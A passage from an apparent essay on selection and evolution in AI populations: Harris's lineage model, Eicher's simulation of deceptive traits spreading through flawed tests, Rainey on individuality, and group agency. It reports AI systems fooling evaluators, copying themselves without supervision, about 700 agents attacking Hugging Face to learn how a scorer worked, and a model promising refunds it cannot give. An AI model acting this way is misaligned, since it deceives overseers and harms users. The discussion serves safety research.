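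AI systems could weaken that control by going feral, that is, by copying themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous. Control could also weaken because developers understand little of what happens inside a neural network, so they may select for something they can't see. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders tamed animals without knowing about DNA, though they admit that breeding experiments sometimes made potatoes poisonous. Their reply is not entirely reassuring, because breeders may discover a harmful trait only after it has hurt someone.

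Markets raise a different problem, because there may be no single breeder. Even if every company chooses its AI with care, the industry may end up with systems that nobody can oversee, and that result would not be anyone's goal. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can produce unintended outcomes, but think regulators and customers will still apply many pressures against selfishness.

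Their reply is weakest on deception. A system that knew how people were selecting it might behave well in order to survive. They answer that this argument threatens to be circular, because the system would already need to be selfish to have a reason to hide its selfishness. That is a fair objection to the idea that selection makes unselfish systems start scheming, but a model can also learn to mislead people because doing so scores better. For example, o3 could have learned to break its promises without first wanting to survive.

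### Programs that design their successors

Boudry and Friederich think that selection still wouldn't be blind if AI systems designed their own successors, because the systems would look ahead. But the foresight would no longer be human. Companies already report that AI does much of this work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this self-reported figure. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it also reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, though writing most of a successor's code doesn't mean deciding what the successor should be like. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed that its system could do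 well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

Harris has modelled a future in which programs design all their successors but people still control the computers. Each program suggests successors with certain probabilities, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give its descendants. The possible programs form a branching tree because Harris assumes that successors keep changing and never return to an earlier design. Genetic mutations, by contrast, are mostly small and can reverse.

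In this model, a program's own fitness may be a poor predictor of how its line will grow. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. B's line overtakes A's in the third round. After ten rounds, one unit of A has become 3 × 1⁹ = 3 units, and one unit of B has become 1 × 2⁹ = 512.

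Harris measures these prospects by the lineage exponent, the factor by which a line multiplies per round on average in the long run. If Z(s) is the size of the line after s rounds, the exponent is

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows without end.

The exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B. A child's exponent can't be higher than its parent's, because everything the child's line achieves also counts towards the parent's. When every program has such an exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below the first program's shrinks to a negligible share of the population. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a related idea when it evaluates a coding agent by its descendants.

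The model does not guarantee that fitness rises. If each program designs only one successor, which is always worse, average fitness can fall towards zero. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value the programs can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability of leaving a locked copy, which is equally fit and can only copy itself. These copies preserve good designs even if later programs are worse.

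Under a weaker condition, where every program has at least a probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself, the line's long-run growth factor is guaranteed only to be at least η times the best fitness it can reach. If η is 0.1 and the best fitness is 5, that minimum is 0.5, so the population could halve every round. Whether the conditions for rising fitness hold therefore depends partly on arrangements that people could make, such as letting each program offer an unaltered copy of itself as a successor. If fitness did rise, the population would show directed behaviour, but people would still set the criterion by choosing where to send computing power.

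Harris declines to attribute intentions to the programs. He accepts that doing so can be useful in some situations, but thinks it doesn't help here because a program's successors follow mechanically from its code and the computer it runs on. This reason is weak on its own, since Dennett takes the intentional stance towards thermostats, which are just as mechanical. A better reason is that the model already includes the probability of every successor, so adding an intention wouldn't improve any prediction. With real systems, nobody knows those probabilities, and an engineer might best predict a coding agent's next change by asking what problem it is trying to fix. Harris also leaves out programs that adjust their designs to what people or other programs do, for which predicting from intentions would be most useful.

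### How deception can spread through test scores

Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and what it gains by fooling the people who evaluate it. Harris proves that if programs inherit the two parts independently, and the conditions for rising fitness hold, evolution maximises both. Before reaching that maximum, evolution can favour a less capable program over a better one. For example, a program with 5 points for capability and none for deception loses to one with 4 for capability and 2 for deception. If both copy themselves exactly and the deceptive program starts as 1 per cent of the population, its share passes 50 per cent in round 26.

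The calculation works even if no program wants to deceive anyone. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators. His result depends on the assumption that deception always adds to fitness. If people caught deceptive programs often enough and withdrew them, deception would reduce fitness, as rule-breaking did under strict inspection.

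Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, found that harmful traits could spread even without a reward for deception itself. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. One is how good it looks on an alignment test, and the other is how good its real effects are. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good but does harm. The computer copies models with high test scores more often and ignores the real effects. In the basic version, if ρ is the correlation between the two numbers, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

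1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs was 25 per cent when the test was unrelated to real effects, and still about 10 per cent when the correlation between them was 0.8. With no correlation, selection raised the average share to about 35 per cent. With a perfect correlation, there were no deceptive beliefs. Stronger selection mostly made the populations settle faster and had little effect on where they ended up.

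In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from three groups, one of which was mostly deceptive. When that group supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, about 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these figures probably exaggerates the effect of selection, because some beliefs from the other groups also look good and do harm.

Eicher then tried to reduce deception by changing the tests and the evaluators. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and made the models' real effects worse. Evaluators that gradually got better at judging real effects lowered the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Combining both changes with mutation lowered the share by 8.7 points and improved the real effects, with no significant fall in scores. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether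 all three are necessary.

These beliefs are only pairs of numbers, and calling one deceptive describes its effects, not an aim. The simulation shows how a flawed test could spread harm through a population, but it can't show how often this happens with real models. It also gives a reason to be cautious about domestication, because even when every round of selection follows a test meant to find good models, a harmful trait can spread if the test rates it as good.

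### New evolutionary individuals

The models of Harris and Eicher both treat AI systems as having offspring. Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's language models as showing "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, so improvements carry over, but the models don't reproduce independently. This description fits a chat service that replaces each version with the next. It fits the Granite family less well, because IBM's model has eighteen children and people can still use the original. People do the copying, but that doesn't rule out reproduction, since farmers also control the breeding of cows.

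Rainey examines how new kinds of evolutionary individual arise. Single cells, for example, once reproduced separately, but some of their descendants became parts of animals that reproduce as wholes. He considers whether something a lineage produces could later become part of a new individual, and calls this an autogenic transition. He also describes cases that go in the opposite direction, such as a contagious cancer in dogs that began as one animal's own cells and now evolves as a separate lineage that harms its hosts. AI systems that people made and then lost control of would be similar in this respect.

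Rainey also describes two ways people and AI could become a combined individual. AI systems that copied themselves might form a partnership with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with the cells they came to live in. Or every child could receive an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, so that people and AI passed from one generation to the next together. Selection could then favour some combinations of person and AI over others, and a feature of the combination could have a selected purpose. But shared descent wouldn't be enough to give the combination a represented goal, just as it isn't enough for the fast copiers.

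### When an aim belongs to a group of agents

Members of an AI family may never interact, but agents working on the same task often do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in an evaluation had joined an attack on Hugging Face in July. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The group could have had this motive, or each agent could have had it separately. When 700 commuters run for the same train, each wants to catch it, but the crowd has no further goal of its own.

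In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give three conditions for agency that apply to people, robots and groups. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how things should be, and the capacity to act on both to change its surroundings. A group also needs a way to form these states from its members' attitudes and keep the states reasonably consistent.

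Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to release a program, and all agree that they should release it only if it works and is safe.

| | Does it work? | Is it safe? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for releasing the program and votes against releasing it. The group could avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and letting the decision follow from them. It would then release the program, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that treats all members and all questions alike can always give a group complete and consistent judgements on connected questions like these. A consistent group must therefore sometimes hold a view that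 most of its members reject, which is why List and Pettit think a group's attitudes are not just a summary of its members' attitudes.

To test whether the aim in July belonged to the group, an investigator could run the same agents separately. They would need realistic histories, as the naming game showed. If each agent still tried to find out how the scorer worked, the members' own aims would explain what happened. If the separate agents did not pursue the aim but the group did, the investigator could look for a shared plan that guided agents who did not have the aim themselves. Changing that plan should change what the group does. The investigator could also give some agents different tasks and see whether the others took over the work those agents left. The number of agents that joined doesn't show whether the aim belonged to the group, because copies of the same model are likely to respond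 similarly to the same situation.

A model family meets these conditions much less well. The Granite family has 147 members, but they have no shared picture of the world, no shared plan and no way of acting together. The family's developer meets the conditions much better. A company has reports about its situation, a strategy and staff who carry it out, and its board can make decisions that most of its employees oppose. When people say that a model family is "trying" to win customers, the goal usually belongs to the company that sells the models.

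### Changing the criterion or changing the model

Tests on a single model can show what that model does, but not whether its relatives do the same or what its descendants will be like. A's fitness of 3, for example, couldn't be used to predict that its line would stop growing. To learn about a line, developers need to test several generations, keep old versions for comparison, and record which weights, data and code went into each new model. Without those records, they may find a fault and be unable to trace its source.

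Suppose a company's customer-service model promises refunds that customers won't get. The company fine-tuned several copies of a public model and kept this one because customers gave it the highest ratings immediately after each chat. The fault could have come from selecting on those ratings, or the model could have inherited it from the public model.

The company could repeat the process with several unrelated public models. If they also start to promise refunds, the selection criterion is probably the cause, and replacing the model would help only until its successor developed the same habit. The company should then change the criterion, for example by asking customers for ratings after they find out whether they will get their money. If the unrelated models don't develop the habit, the company could check other descendants of the original public model. If those make the same promises even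 though their developers used different criteria, the habit probably came from their common ancestor, and the company should start from another model or train the habit out of this one.

A new criterion also does not change models already in use. Even if the ratings caused the problem, the company still has to retrain or withdraw the current model, or that model will keep promising refunds.
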